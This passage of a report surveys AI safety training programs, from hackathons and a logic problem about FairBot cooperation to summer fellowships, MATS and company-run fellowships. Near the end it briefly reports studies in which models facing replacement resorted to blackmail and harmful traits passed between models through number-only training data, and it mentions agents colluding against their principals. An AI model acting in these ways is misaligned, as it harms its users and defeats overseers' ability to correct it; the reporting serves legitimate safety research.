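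At a hackathon, people form teams, build something small and present it within two or three days. According to Larkin, Apart Research scheduled its Swarm Alignment Hackathon for the weekend of 6 to 8 November 2026. These events let people find out whether they enjoy the work without rearranging their lives. But much of research consists of finding out why an experiment failed and trying again, and a weekend leaves little time for that. Hackathons probably work best as an addition to something longer. ARENA included one in its eighth round, and participants liked having a second self-contained project.

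### Open problems for mathematicians

Some people already have research skills and need only a suitable question. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) invites working mathematicians into the field and groups open problems by the kind of mathematics they need. Logic and game theory apply to cooperation between AI systems, probability to what it means for a system to have goals, algebra to how models represent concepts, and analysis and geometry to what happens during training. Each section explains a theorem and ends with at least one problem for readers with no AI safety experience.

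The first problem comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In one version, the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against an equivalent program with different formatting. A better program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it.

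Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each needs a proof about the other before it will act. A theorem in logic by Löb gets them out. Write φ for the statement "both FairBots cooperate" and □φ for "φ has a proof" in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Löb's theorem can then be put as follows:

if arithmetic proves (□φ → φ), then arithmetic proves φ.

If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will eventually find it and cooperate, which makes φ true. This reasoning can be formalized in arithmetic, so arithmetic proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, it also proves φ, so both programs cooperate. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as arithmetic proves only true statements about what the programs do.

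This version of FairBot may search forever. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch devised a version that checks only proofs of up to *k* symbols, and two copies of it cooperate if *k* is large enough. Levine asks how large *k* must be. More exactly, if the first line of Löb's argument has a proof of *k* symbols, how long might the shortest proof of the argument's conclusion be? As an easier start, Levine suggests programming the search for two simple agents and recording the smallest *k* at which they cooperate.

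This is a good entry point for a logician, who can use existing expertise at once and check whether an answer is correct without relying on a mentor's opinion. Its link to practical safety is much weaker, because today's AI agents run on neural networks, and nobody can prove much about what a network will do from its weights. Levine calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept and warns that agents able to read each other could also collude against the people they work for. The invitation comes with no team, salary or deadline. It dates only from September 2026, so it is too early to know whether anyone will enter the field through it.

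### Where newcomers get stuck

Many first projects are too small to reveal much about a person's ability. A project done for five hours a week over three months takes about 65 hours, less than two weeks of full-time work. ARENA allows one week for its final project, including time for careers advice, and several participants wanted longer. Mentors also usually choose the question, so a good result is better evidence of someone's ability to carry out a plan than of their ability to make one. TARA's organisers are considering ready-made project proposals, which would probably improve the results but give participants even less practice in choosing a question.

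Supervisors can also be too busy or drop out. SPAR has about three mentees for every mentor, so a mentor who gives only two hours a week has 40 minutes for each. Most mentors have other work that comes first. Figures on how often supervisors drop out seem not to have been published, but both large programs have taken steps that would help. AI Safety Camp requires its leads to do part of the research themselves. Kairos' *SPAR Research Manager* advertises for staff to support mentors and mentees, and these staff should be able to notice when a project has become inactive.

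Papers often remain unfinished because three months is a short time to do research and write it up, and people then have to continue in their spare time. SPAR claims in *Research program for AI risks* that most projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors, but gives no count. Preprints are posted online before review, so the claim could be true even if few papers pass review.

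AI Safety Camp has faced the same criticism. One commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* found only two papers from 2022 or later on the camp's list, although 52 people had attended the latest completed edition. Another replied that the list had only eight papers in total, going back to 2018, so the rate had hardly fallen. The organisers said that most of the camp's value lay in what participants learned and did later, and Holton and Yagudin, whom the camp commissioned to assess it, also considered more than its papers. The organisers are right that papers are a poor measure of a program for beginners, though a beginner without one has less to show when applying to the next program.

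Programs for beginners have become competitive. ARENA had about 280 applications for its sixth round and 370 for its seventh. Its eighth had 571 applications and began with 27 people. Twelve of the 26 who finished had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight were already doing AI safety work or a fellowship, or had just finished one. ARENA says that it is "not a true entry-level AI safety programme".

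Each program has an incentive to choose people who need it least, since they are easiest to teach and most likely to do well afterwards. ML4Good looks for people who have already taken a course or read widely. TARA's organisers want more applicants so they can be more selective, and would consider adding a coding test and interviews. SPAR's *Advice for applying* recommends that technical applicants work through ARENA's curriculum and reproduce some papers before they apply. It also advises beginners to look beyond famous mentors. In autumn 2025, SPAR's most popular project drew 249 applications and its least popular drew five.

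## What undergraduates contribute and learn as researchers

A student who does research full-time for ten weeks in the summer works about 400 hours, roughly six times as many as someone who spends five hours a week on a SPAR project. Four groups have offered undergraduates paid, full-time summer research. All four first covered existential risk as a whole, not only AI. They all still run programs, but most have since narrowed their subject, and two have moved away from undergraduates.

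### Four summer fellowships

| Program | Earlier terms | Latest terms | Who can apply now | Subjects now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 2022: 10 weeks, $7,500 | Summer 2026: 10 weeks, $8,000 | Stanford students | AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate |
| Cambridge, now ERA | 2022: 10 weeks, £5,600 | Winter 2027: 10 weeks, £10,000 | Anyone aged 18 or over | AI |
| Swiss initiative, now Pivotal Research | 2022: 8 weeks, 6,000 francs | Summer 2026: 9 weeks, £6,000 or £8,000 | Anyone aged 18 or over | Mostly AI, some biosecurity |
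| Chicago | 2025: 10 weeks, $7,500 plus housing | Summer 2026: 10 weeks, $10,000 plus housing | Students and early-career researchers who may work in the US | AI and nuclear security |

Stanford's program has kept the widest range of subjects. In its call for applications, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (2026) promises each student weekly advice from a mentor, who may be a professor, a postdoctoral researcher or someone from industry. Students also attend weekly seminars and finish with a poster and a presentation. In 2022 the program took 33 people, about two-thirds of whom worked remotely. It now takes only Stanford students, who must be on campus.

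Nandini Shiralkar founded the Cambridge program during the pandemic, according to Trinity College, Cambridge. In 2022 it had about 650 applicants for 24 places. A year later, under its new name, ERA (2023) still sought work on any existential risk and particularly encouraged undergraduates to apply. It paid fellows about £4,800 for eight weeks, based on a salary of £31,200 a year, and gave them free accommodation. The current program covers only AI and gives each fellow a research manager as well as a mentor, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. Undergraduates may still apply, but the next round runs from 18 January to 26 March 2027, when most of them have classes. ERA (2026) addresses its latest call to researchers and entrepreneurs, "including PhD students".

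The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) went through a similar change. Under that name, it held its fellowship in Geneva and welcomed research on all global catastrophic risks (CHERI, 2023). The following year it became Pivotal Research and moved the program to London (Pivotal Research, 2024). Fellows now meet a mentor and a research manager every week. Pivotal Research (2026) puts its usual acceptance rate at around 3%, compared with about 26% in 2022. Past fellows include first-year undergraduates, but undergraduates compete for places with doctoral students and experienced professionals.

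The University of Chicago (2025) advertised a fellowship at its Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab, covering AI, pathogens, nuclear weapons and pressures such as climate-driven migration. By the next summer, the fellowship covered only AI and nuclear security, according to *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* (2026). The program takes 15 to 20 people and expects those with technical projects to have completed ARENA's curriculum or something similar.

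Funding may explain part of the shift towards AI. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* records that the Chicago grant came through a request for work on risks from "transformative AI", although the fellowship then covered other threats too. The shift also matched fellows' opinions. In 2022, those at Stanford, Cambridge and the Swiss program most often ranked AI as the greatest existential risk, and fewer put climate change first at the end of the summer than at the start. Undergraduates can now study extreme climate change in one of these four programs only if they already attend Stanford.

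ERA and Pivotal publish alumni outcomes but don't separate fellows who came as undergraduates from those who already had a master's degree or a career. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of its more than 200 fellows, with employers that include the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and Apollo Research. Pivotal, which has 129 alumni, lists similar employers, as well as doctoral places at Oxford and Stanford. ERA said its 2023 alumni profiles were not meant as proof of its impact. Pivotal reports an average quality score of 8.8 out of 10 but cautions that satisfaction is easy to game and is not the same as research impact.

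### Who does what in a project

Students can do most of the work in a small research project. In policy, they might compare the safety rules published by several AI companies and draft a report. In a technical project, they might assemble test questions, write code to run them on a model and plot the results. AI systems can do a growing share of this work too. Choosing a research question is harder, because a beginner rarely knows what others have tried or how long an experiment will take.

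Some undergraduates and recent graduates do choose their own research projects. In 2022, fellows at three of the programs estimated how much of their project idea had been their own. Nearly every Stanford fellow who answered said less than half, while most Cambridge fellows said more than half. Much of this difference probably comes from how each program matched fellows with mentors. Cambridge looked for a mentor to suit the project a fellow wanted to do. Stanford did not ask applicants for a proposal, and its staff only sometimes considered their preferences.

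The programs still disagree about whether fellows should start with their own question or with a mentor. XLab tells applicants that its fellowship is "not intended to be a research assistantship". Fellows pick their own question, defend its importance, choose their methods and find an expert to advise them, with help from staff. Pivotal Research introduced a "mentor-first" approach in *Applications Open Pivotal 2025 Q3 Research Fellowship* (2025). People apply to particular mentors so that projects are well planned from the first day.

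There is a good case for Pivotal's method in a nine-week program, because a fellow who spends three weeks finding a question has only six left to answer it. XLab's method gives fellows more practice at the part of research they will find hardest later, but it requires them to know the field well when they arrive, which few second-year students do. Most undergraduates would probably learn more by working on someone else's question first.

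Supervising students takes time that mentors could spend on their own research. An hour a week for ten weeks is ten hours, and reading drafts or finding errors in code could easily double that. If a student produces in one summer what the mentor could have done in three weeks, the mentor gains two weeks of work by spending one week on supervision, but loses a week by spending four. The arrangement may still be worthwhile if the student improves, or if the mentor would never have done the project. Research managers at ERA, Pivotal and XLab save mentors some of this time by handling problems that don't need an expert.

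Students can also start with something much smaller than a fellowship. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research organisation that Seth Baum directs, has invited people to write in for advice since 2019. *Open Call for Advisees and Collaborators, September 2024* (Baum, 2024) welcomes students from any field and offers anything from a short email exchange to work on a project.

Few of these conversations lead to research. According to GCRI's *Summary of the 2021 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2021), 96 people responded that year and the institute spoke to 81 of them. It later named 12 people fellows for their work on its projects. Eight of them had come through that year's program, so about one in ten of the people the institute spoke to became a substantial collaborator. The institute held 99 calls, which would have taken about 75 hours if each lasted 45 minutes. That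 is a modest amount of time for eight collaborators, though some were probably well past their undergraduate years. The program has since shrunk, with 28 people responding in the autumn of 2024, according to Baum's *Summary of the 2024 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2024).

GCRI lists nine publications from 2013 to 2021 that its staff wrote with outsiders who had not finished a PhD or were at a similar career stage. Six have one of these outsiders as first author. They include papers on how humanity might recover from a global catastrophe and on who should be liable for harm caused by robots. The first author is usually the person who did most of the work, so these collaborators probably did much more than look up references. But the order of names isn't enough to tell who thought of the question or rewrote the first draft. Some journals print a statement of each author's contribution,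 which is much better evidence, and student programs could ask for one with every project with almost no extra effort.

### What fellows gained from a summer

The Stanford, Cambridge and Swiss programs gave their 2022 fellows the same questionnaires at the start, middle and end of the summer. Of 78 fellows, 68 answered at least one questionnaire and 50 answered the last. The questionnaires were anonymous, and the organisers could match first and last answers for only 25 people, so the results give a rough picture at best.

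On average, fellows felt no more comfortable taking on a long research project at the end than at the start. Most improved slightly, but a few became much less confident. Yet they counted learning to do research among the most valuable parts of the summer. They rated their gain in research skill at 5.7 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant as much as they would expect from an ordinary academic internship.

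These answers may be compatible. Someone who has spent ten weeks on a hard problem knows better what research demands, so they may be more skilled without feeling more comfortable. Or the fellows may have learned less than they wanted to believe. Their comfort with starting an organisation or running a large event rose more than their comfort with research, although the programs were meant to teach research. That looks more like a general rise in confidence than the effect of good supervision. Mentors' ratings of the same fellows in June and August would have helped to show which explanation is right.

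Enjoyment is a poor guide to learning. One Cambridge fellow rated the program 7 out of 10 for enjoyment but 1 out of 10 for gain in research skill, and reported losing 200 hours to organisational problems.

The summer also had little effect on what most fellows planned to do. At the start, they estimated on average about an 80% chance that they would spend at least five years in work closely related to existential risk. That left little room for an increase, and the estimate did not rise.

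Programs that admitted newcomers changed people's views more. Chicago took only its own students in 2022, and about two-thirds were new to existential risk. Its organiser reported a dramatic rise in how important those newcomers thought the subject was. The Swiss program chose some people who knew less about the subject, and its fellows changed their plans more, in both directions. After the eight weeks, four of them were much less likely to expect a career in the field.

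Meeting people may have mattered as much as the research. Fellows who worked at least partly in person finished the summer with about ten people they would feel comfortable asking for career help, compared with four for fully remote fellows. They also expected to stay in touch with about five people, compared with two for remote fellows. Those who met for only part of the program did about as well as those who were together throughout, which suggests that a remote program could get most of the benefit by bringing fellows together for a week or two.

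### Evidence from science education

Science departments have taken undergraduates into their laboratories for decades, so there is far more evidence about student research in general, but most of it is weak. The US National Academies' *Undergraduate Research Experiences for STEM Students* (2017) concluded that students value these experiences and that the experiences help to broaden participation in science. But it classed much of the evidence as descriptive and said that researchers had not studied internships well. Summer fellowships on existential risk are closer to internships than to the laboratory courses that have received more attention.

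*Undergraduate research experiences* (Linn, Palmer and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 60 studies, more than half of which relied on students' own assessments of their progress in surveys or interviews. The most convincing studies found that students benefited from mentoring and came to understand better how science works. However, the ideas they picked up were often fragmented. For example, a student may learn to run one kind of experiment well without being able to explain why the result matters.

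Self-selection is a problem even for studies that measure something more solid, such as whether students stay in science. Students who sign up for research already like it more than those who don't. The difference between the two groups therefore has two parts:

observed gap = effect of doing research + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose 80% of students who do research go on to a scientific career, compared with 50% of other students. If 70% of the first group would have done so without the research, then the research accounts for 10 points of the 30-point gap, and self-selection explains the other 20.

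One way to reduce this problem is to compare people who all wanted to take part. In the 1990s, Biren Nagda and colleagues compared students in a University of Michigan research scheme with similar applicants who had not got a place. The scheme made some groups more likely to stay at university. The effect was strongest for African American students, and stronger for second-year students than for first-years. This is good evidence that research can keep students who might otherwise leave, but existential-risk fellowships mostly choose students who are unlikely to drop out.

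Another study found larger effects but could not remove as much of the self-selection. The University of Texas at Austin runs a three-semester research course for new students. In 2016 Stacia Rodenbusch and colleagues matched students who took it with others of similar backgrounds and school records. They estimated that completing all three semesters raised the chance of graduating with a science, technology, engineering or mathematics degree from 71% to 94%, and the chance of graduating within six years from 66% to 83%. It had no significant effect on grades.

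The true effect is probably smaller than those 23 and 17 percentage points. Matching can only account for what the university recorded, and motivation is hard to record. Counting only people who completed the course inflates the estimates further, because those who lost interest in science were more likely to leave early. The course lasts much longer than a summer and takes people at the start of their degrees, when their plans are easier to change.

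An existential-risk program could get better evidence by choosing at random among applicants it considered equally good, then following both those it admitted and those it turned down. One summer would provide too few people. If 80% of 24 admitted applicants and 60% of 24 rejected applicants entered the field, the difference would be 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 13 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 100 people in each group, the standard error would fall to about 6 points, but reaching that number would require several programs to pool their applicants or one program to repeat the lottery for about four years.

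### A PhD or direct entry

Students who enjoy their first research project often have to decide whether to do a PhD or go straight into fellowships and jobs. A PhD takes three or four years in Britain and usually five or more in the United States, while most fellowships last a few months.

Fellowships tend to pay better than doctoral stipends while they last. Britain's public research councils set a minimum stipend of £20,780 for doctoral students in 2025-26, and ERA pays almost half that for ten weeks. But fellows, unlike doctoral students, often don't know where the next year's money is coming from. Pivotal offers extensions of up to six months for strong projects and reports that about 90% were accepted in its last cohort. ERA funds some of its best fellows for six months or more. When the funding ends, fellows need a job, a grant or another fellowship.

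Supervision is harder to compare. Pivotal's fellows see both a mentor and a research manager every week, which is more attention than many doctoral students get. But a doctoral supervisor can watch someone develop over several years and let them recover from a failed project. The quality of doctoral supervision varies enormously, and many universities have no professor who works on AI safety. Universities and governments everywhere recognise a doctorate, whereas a fellowship is mainly useful as a credential with employers who know the program.

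Adam Gleave, who runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, argued in 2024 that more people entering AI safety should do a PhD. He thinks it is a strong way to learn to develop and judge research ideas, skills people need to lead research, and that independent research and engineering jobs are usually much worse at teaching them. XLab was more optimistic about what people can do without long training, arguing in its 2026 announcement that the AI safety literature is still shallow enough for dedicated junior researchers to reach the frontier within months.

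XLab is probably right about how quickly someone can catch up on a narrow topic, but Gleave's argument is about a different skill, knowing what to do next. XLab values that skill too, and describes its fellowship as practice for leading a research program. XLab and Gleave disagree about whether people can learn the skill in months or need years, and nobody seems to have tested this by following similar people who took each route.

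Beliefs about the pace of AI can change the answer. ERA thinks the next two or three years could be critical. An American student who starts a PhD in 2026 would probably finish in 2031 or later, and so would be a student throughout that period.

In a simple model of this trade-off, a new researcher has *T* years in which they can still make a difference. Someone who enters directly spends half a year in training and then does one unit of useful work a year, for a total of *T* − 0.5 units. Someone who does a five-year PhD produces *a* units a year during it and *b* units a year afterwards, for a total of 5*a* + *b*(*T* − 5) if *T* is at least five.

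If doctoral research is half as useful as a direct entrant's work (*a* = 0.5), and the PhD makes someone 50% more productive afterwards (*b* = 1.5), the PhD is better only when *T* is more than nine years. If the doctoral research is mostly about safety (*a* = 0.8), the threshold falls to six years. If *a* stays at 0.5 but the PhD makes someone only 20% more productive (*b* = 1.2), the threshold rises to 15 years.

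These numbers are invented, but they show that a student's choice of supervisor and topic can matter as much as their beliefs about AI. A PhD spent on safety research is much less risky than one spent on something unrelated in the hope of switching later. The model also assumes that a direct entrant finds work, which is far from certain when a program like Pivotal turns down about 97% of its applicants.

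Students don't have to commit to one route permanently. Some Pivotal alumni have gone on to PhDs, and one former ERA fellow says the program helped them move their existing doctoral research towards AI safety. The 2022 fellows thought their summer had made them stronger candidates for academic jobs, but not for industry jobs. It seems sensible for an undergraduate who is unsure to apply for both PhDs and fellowships. Pivotal's main application form takes most people less than an hour, and a student who starts a PhD can still leave if a better job comes up.

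## Full-time research fellowships

A full-time fellowship resembles the first few months of a PhD. A newcomer joins an experienced researcher, chooses a research question, works on it for about 40 hours a week and presents the results. MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, has published unusually detailed accounts of its program. MATS (2026) reports more than 500 researchers and 100 mentors so far.

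### A fellow's time at MATS

Applicants to MATS choose one or more "streams", each run by a mentor or a group of mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors rank the applicants, applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to decide its offers. The winter 2027 cohort will spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, from 19 January to 10 April. MATS will pay each fellow $6,400 a month and cover housing, meals and travel.

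How fellows get a project depends on the mentor. In the autumn 2026 streams that MATS lists, a group building tests of defensive cybersecurity sets the direction and lets fellows decide how to pursue it. Two biosecurity streams offer a shortlist of projects. Another mentor accepts almost any useful biosecurity project, meets the fellow for half an hour every Monday and Thursday, and warns applicants not to expect help with debugging code.

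Anthropic's researchers run a joint stream and pitch their projects at the start. Fellows have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences, and begin their assigned project in the second week. This seems a good system for a short program, because a project that sounds excellent in a pitch can fail at the first experiment. Among the summer 2023 fellows, about a quarter had complete control over their direction, another quarter took an assigned project or picked one from a list, and the rest were in between.

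MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. In winter 2023-24, the median fellow reported two hours a week and the average was three, so a few mentors must have given much more. Fellows spend the rest of the week working alone or with each other, with help from seminars, workshops and a research manager, who keeps projects on course without directing the science.

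Fellows also need computing power to run experiments on rented chips or to send large numbers of questions to commercial models. For winter 2027, MATS offers up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects and $8,000 on others, though its application page lists a flat $24,000. In summer 2026, each fellow had $12,000 for the whole program.

About halfway through, fellows write a research plan. In winter 2023-24, the plan had to describe a way AI could cause serious harm, explain how the research would help prevent it, and set out the work. Former fellows marked the plans out of 100, and the median score was 76.

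The plan also served as a draft application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which many fellows hoped would pay for their next few months. Forty-two applied and 30 got a grant. At the start of the program, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about writing a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. One of the fund's grantmakers ran a workshop on how the fund made decisions, which probably helped.

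The 12 weeks end with a symposium for people who work in AI safety. Fellows used to give ten-minute talks there, but those in the summer 2026 program were asked to present posters.

About three-quarters of fellows then stay on for an extension, which accounts for around 60% of all the time people spend at MATS. In 2024-25 the extension lasted about four months, according to MATS's *Program Overview*, and fellows needed a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund or another funder. It now lasts 6 to 12 months, and MATS funds it. Staff decide who continues based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's plan and poster. The first 12 weeks are therefore much like a trial period for a research post that can last more than a year.

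The new arrangement is much better for fellows, who no longer have to look for money in the middle of a project. But it removes a useful check, because fellows who needed an outside grant had to convince somebody with no stake in MATS that their research was worth continuing.

### From coaches to research managers

In summer 2023, MATS employed five coaches to help fellows with planning, productivity, career decisions and difficult conversations. Meetings were optional, and 49 of the 60 fellows booked one. The coaches did not tell mentors what fellows said, because mentors also judged whether fellows should continue, and fellows might otherwise hide their problems.

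Because the coaching was confidential, mentors didn't hear about problems they could have solved. Two fellows with the same mentor might also see different coaches, so nobody noticed when both were stuck for the same reason. That autumn, MATS tried another system with Ethan Perez, a mentor from Anthropic. A staff member met each of his fellows every week and asked how the project was going, what was slowing it down, how much computing power they needed and whether they had any feedback for him. Perez then received a written summary. He said the summaries were almost as useful as his own individual check-ins, and MATS adopted the system for most of the next cohort.

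Replacing coaching with research management seems to have helped mentors more than fellows. The median fellow in winter 2023-24 valued research management at $1,000 and thought it had added ten productive hours. Fellows who used the earlier coaching had valued it only slightly less, at $750 and eight hours. The median mentor, who had received nothing comparable before, valued research management at $3,000. These are guesses about hypothetical payments, so the exact amounts mean little, but saving mentors' time is valuable when mentors are scarce.

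Fellows lost some privacy in exchange, because a fellow who is badly behind now has to decide whether to tell someone who reports to the mentor. MATS planned to share information only with the fellow's consent, though, and separate community managers still deal with conflicts and personal difficulties. In winter 2023-24, the community manager's help added no productive hours for the median fellow but 170 across the cohort, because a few fellows needed it a lot.

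In the same winter, 95% of MATS mentors said that time spent on one more fellow would come out of their own projects. Fewer mentors than expected found that MATS had advanced their research agenda, probably because a beginner can't do much in ten weeks. More said they had helped new researchers and learned to supervise. One estimated that the experience had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months, and planned to take two or three interns that summer instead of one or two. If that is typical, MATS also benefits people who never attend it.

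### Other changes since 2023

After the summer 2023 program, MATS concluded that some fellows were unlikely to do research valuable enough to justify their mentors' time, and that it could have identified those fellows from their applications. It tightened its screening, starting with programming tests for some applicants to technical streams.

MATS also cut pay from $40 to $30 an hour. In a survey, former fellows said they would have come for $13.50 an hour on average, and 35% said they would have come for nothing. MATS recognised that the survey missed anyone who had stayed away because the pay was too low, and that people who had enjoyed the program might forget how unsure they had been before joining. It went ahead because the savings paid for about 18 more fellows. It heard of one person who decided not to apply because of the lower rate.

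That was probably the right decision when money limited the number of places, but MATS has since reversed it. The winter 2027 stipend works out at $40 an hour for a 40-hour week, compared with about $31 in summer 2026. Inflation accounts for part of the increase since 2023, and competition from companies may account for some of the rest.

MATS has also reduced its teaching. In summer 2023, fellows were supposed to take a four-session course on alignment before they arrived, but a quarter attended no sessions and only about 15% attended all four. Many mentors had assigned their own reading, and some told fellows to give the course low priority. MATS replaced the course with seven weekly discussions on questions such as how hard alignment is. The median fellow attended four, and more than half the fellows wanted fewer, so MATS decided to make them voluntary. It also cut seminars from 23 to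 12. People who come to do research apparently don't want much of a curriculum, and MATS now warns applicants who want one that the program may not suit them.

MATS now covers a wider range of subjects. In winter 2023-24, 37% of the talks featured mechanistic interpretability, which traces a neural network's calculations in detail. MATS considered this share too high. It also worried that a program of about 60 fellows could skew a field that it then estimated at about 500 technical researchers. The program now has seven tracks, including policy, systems security, biosecurity and one for people who want to found organisations. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year.

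The number of mentors at MATS has grown faster than the number of fellows. In summer 2023, the program had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, or four fellows per mentor. According to Longterm Wiki, it had 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, or about 1.2 fellows per mentor. Some mentors share fellows, so each fellow doesn't necessarily get three times as much attention. Still, a shortage of mentors no longer looks like the main limit on the program.

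### Who becomes a fellow

In winter 2023-24, 48% of MATS fellows were studying for a degree. Another 17% had a master's as their highest degree, 10% had finished a PhD, and 3% had no university education. In the previous summer's cohort, about 30% were students and 13% had PhDs.

MATS does not require experience in AI safety. Its ideal applicant knows as much about the field as one of BlueDot Impact's courses teaches, and has either technical research experience at roughly postgraduate level or a background in policy. Newcomers are therefore usually new to AI safety, and much less often new to research. About half of the fellows come from outside the United States.

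At the start of the winter 2023-24 program, fellows also chose the most likely description of what they would have done if MATS hadn't existed. More than a third said they would have researched alignment anyway, 24% on their own and 13% with a mentor. Twenty-one per cent said they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% said they would have taken classes.

For these people, the benefit of MATS is the difference between doing research with and without its support. That difference could still be large, since two-thirds of them would have had no mentor. The answers are more useful than those in most such surveys because fellows gave them before the program, when they had less reason to credit MATS with changing their lives. But they cover only one winter, and a student who would have gone back to classes might still have entered the field a year later.

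Fellows reported modest improvement. On a ten-point scale, they raised their rating of their own technical skill by 1.5 points on average and their ability to steer a research project by 1.35. More than 60% still considered their publication record an obstacle to a research career when they left, which is another reason for a long extension.

### How the other programs compare

Anthropic's fellowship began in 2025 and OpenAI's in September 2026. Both pay far more than MATS. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic's job description lists a stipend of $3,850 a week in the United States and £2,310 in Britain, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. OpenAI (2026) announced a monthly stipend without giving an amount, but Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) reports the same $3,850 a week and a limit of $15,000 a month for computing.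 The Brazilian magazine mistakenly gives Anthropic's computing budget as its fellows' stipend.

The AI Alignment Foundation offers a shorter program with AE Studio, a company that works on less popular approaches to alignment. ERA and Pivotal, which began as summer programs for students, are the main British alternatives.

| Program | Length | Pay and computing | Place | Who supervises | Experience expected |
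|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $19,200, housing and meals; up to $8,000 or $16,000 a month for computing | Berkeley or London | Mentors from many organisations, plus a research manager | Research potential; none in AI safety |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | 4 months | $3,850 or £2,310 a week; about $15,000 a month for computing | Berkeley, London or remote | Anthropic researchers | Fluent Python and a strong technical background |
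| OpenAI, 2026-27 | 21 weeks | $3,850 a week; up to $15,000 a month for computing | Berkeley or remote | OpenAI researchers | Research ability; no particular degree |
| AI Alignment Foundation, 2026 | 8 weeks | $12,000; computing covered | Remote | The foundation's alignment team, plus a daily research manager | Strong machine learning |
| ERA, winter 2027 | 10 weeks | £10,000 | Cambridge | A mentor and a research manager | Open to anyone aged 18 or over |
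| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 9 weeks | £6,000 or £8,000 | London | A mentor and a research manager | Open to anyone aged 18 or over |

OpenAI's program runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, so a fellow who stays throughout would earn about $81,000. Either company pays 2.4 times as much per week as MATS, although MATS provides a room and meals in two expensive places. The computing budgets are much closer, and a technical fellow's budget may now be slightly larger at MATS than at Anthropic.

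Astra belongs to Constellation, a nonprofit with a large AI safety office in Berkeley. It ran alongside MATS in winter 2023-24 and paid the same $30 an hour. It now takes field-builders as well as researchers. At LASR Labs in London, fellows work in small teams, and each team writes a paper with one supervisor. The supervisor can help several people in the same meeting, and the team is more likely to finish a paper, but each fellow makes fewer of the decisions.

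Programs also differ in the extensions they offer. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), which has an office beside Harvard, offers up to four more months, and about half of its first fellows received funding to continue. For someone choosing between programs, the chance of an extension probably matters more than a few thousand dollars of stipend.

### What changes when a company runs the fellowship

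Fellows at AI companies generally don't work on the company's unreleased models. OpenAI gives its fellows API credits but no access to internal systems. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and publicly available services, so an independent researcher with enough money could run many of the same experiments.

Fellows get regular contact with the company's researchers, who know which experiments have already failed and which results the company could use. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) from only a few examples. Anthropic says this work became a key part of the safeguards on its models, and few outside researchers can expect their results to be used so directly.

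Independent programs offer some of the same contact with company researchers. Anthropic's researchers supervise fellows at MATS through a very similar system of pitches and preferences, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also supply mentors. The programs differ most clearly in who chooses the research subjects and who gets the first chance to hire the fellows afterwards.

Anthropic's mentors propose projects that fit the company's research priorities. OpenAI's priorities range from robustness and privacy to the oversight of AI agents. Both companies favour experiments. MATS also takes mathematicians who want to explain neural networks from first principles at the Alignment Research Center, and people who want to plan stockpiles of protective equipment for a pandemic.

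A company could also avoid research that makes it look bad, though Anthropic has published at least one such study. Its fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated offices, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict between goals, models from several companies, including Anthropic, resorted to harmful behaviour such as blackmail.

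In another project, fellows found that a model with a preference for owls can pass it on to a second model through training data made up only of numbers. Harmful tendencies can spread the same way, even after researchers filter the data, as long as the two models share a base model. This is an unwelcome finding for any company that trains new models on the output of old ones. The two projects are good evidence that Anthropic lets fellows publish unwelcome results, but outsiders can't see which projects its mentors decided not to pitch.

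Recruitment is an explicit purpose of Anthropic's program. In its job description, the company seeks people interested in a full-time role there and reports that over 40% of earlier fellows received an offer. More recently, it reported that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined it to work on safety. The first figure counts offers and the second counts hires, so they don't show a decline. Four months of working together is a much better test than an interview for both the fellow and the company. But a nonprofit that wants to hire the same person has to compete with an employer that has already paid them well and knows their work.

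Anthropic's fellowships now cover more than safety research. USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering careers service, lists five tracks for the cohort starting in January 2027: safety, security, reinforcement learning, the performance of machine-learning systems, and economics and policy. Work on reinforcement learning and system performance can help with safety, but it is also central to capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Applicants who want to reduce risk therefore have good reason to check the particular project before accepting a place.

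OpenAI's fellowship drew some suspicion when the company announced it in April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* notes that the announcement appeared on social media hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams. The timing proves very little, since a company can't arrange mentors, offices and an application process in a few hours. A more serious concern is that fellows without access to internal systems can't do the work of an internal safety team, however good their research is.

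Constellation, a nonprofit in Berkeley, manages applications and interviews for Anthropic, provides a workspace for both companies' fellows and runs Astra. This makes it easy for people in different programs to meet. It also means that one organization is involved in a large share of the field's best-paid entry-level positions.

Citizenship can determine which fellowships are open to an applicant. Anthropic's mid-2026 terms require fellows to already have permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and the company does not sponsor visas for them. MATS sponsors J-1 visas, which the United States issues for educational and cultural exchanges. For a strong applicant in India or Brazil, an independent program such as MATS may be the only realistic way to spend three months in Berkeley.

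### Policy fellowships

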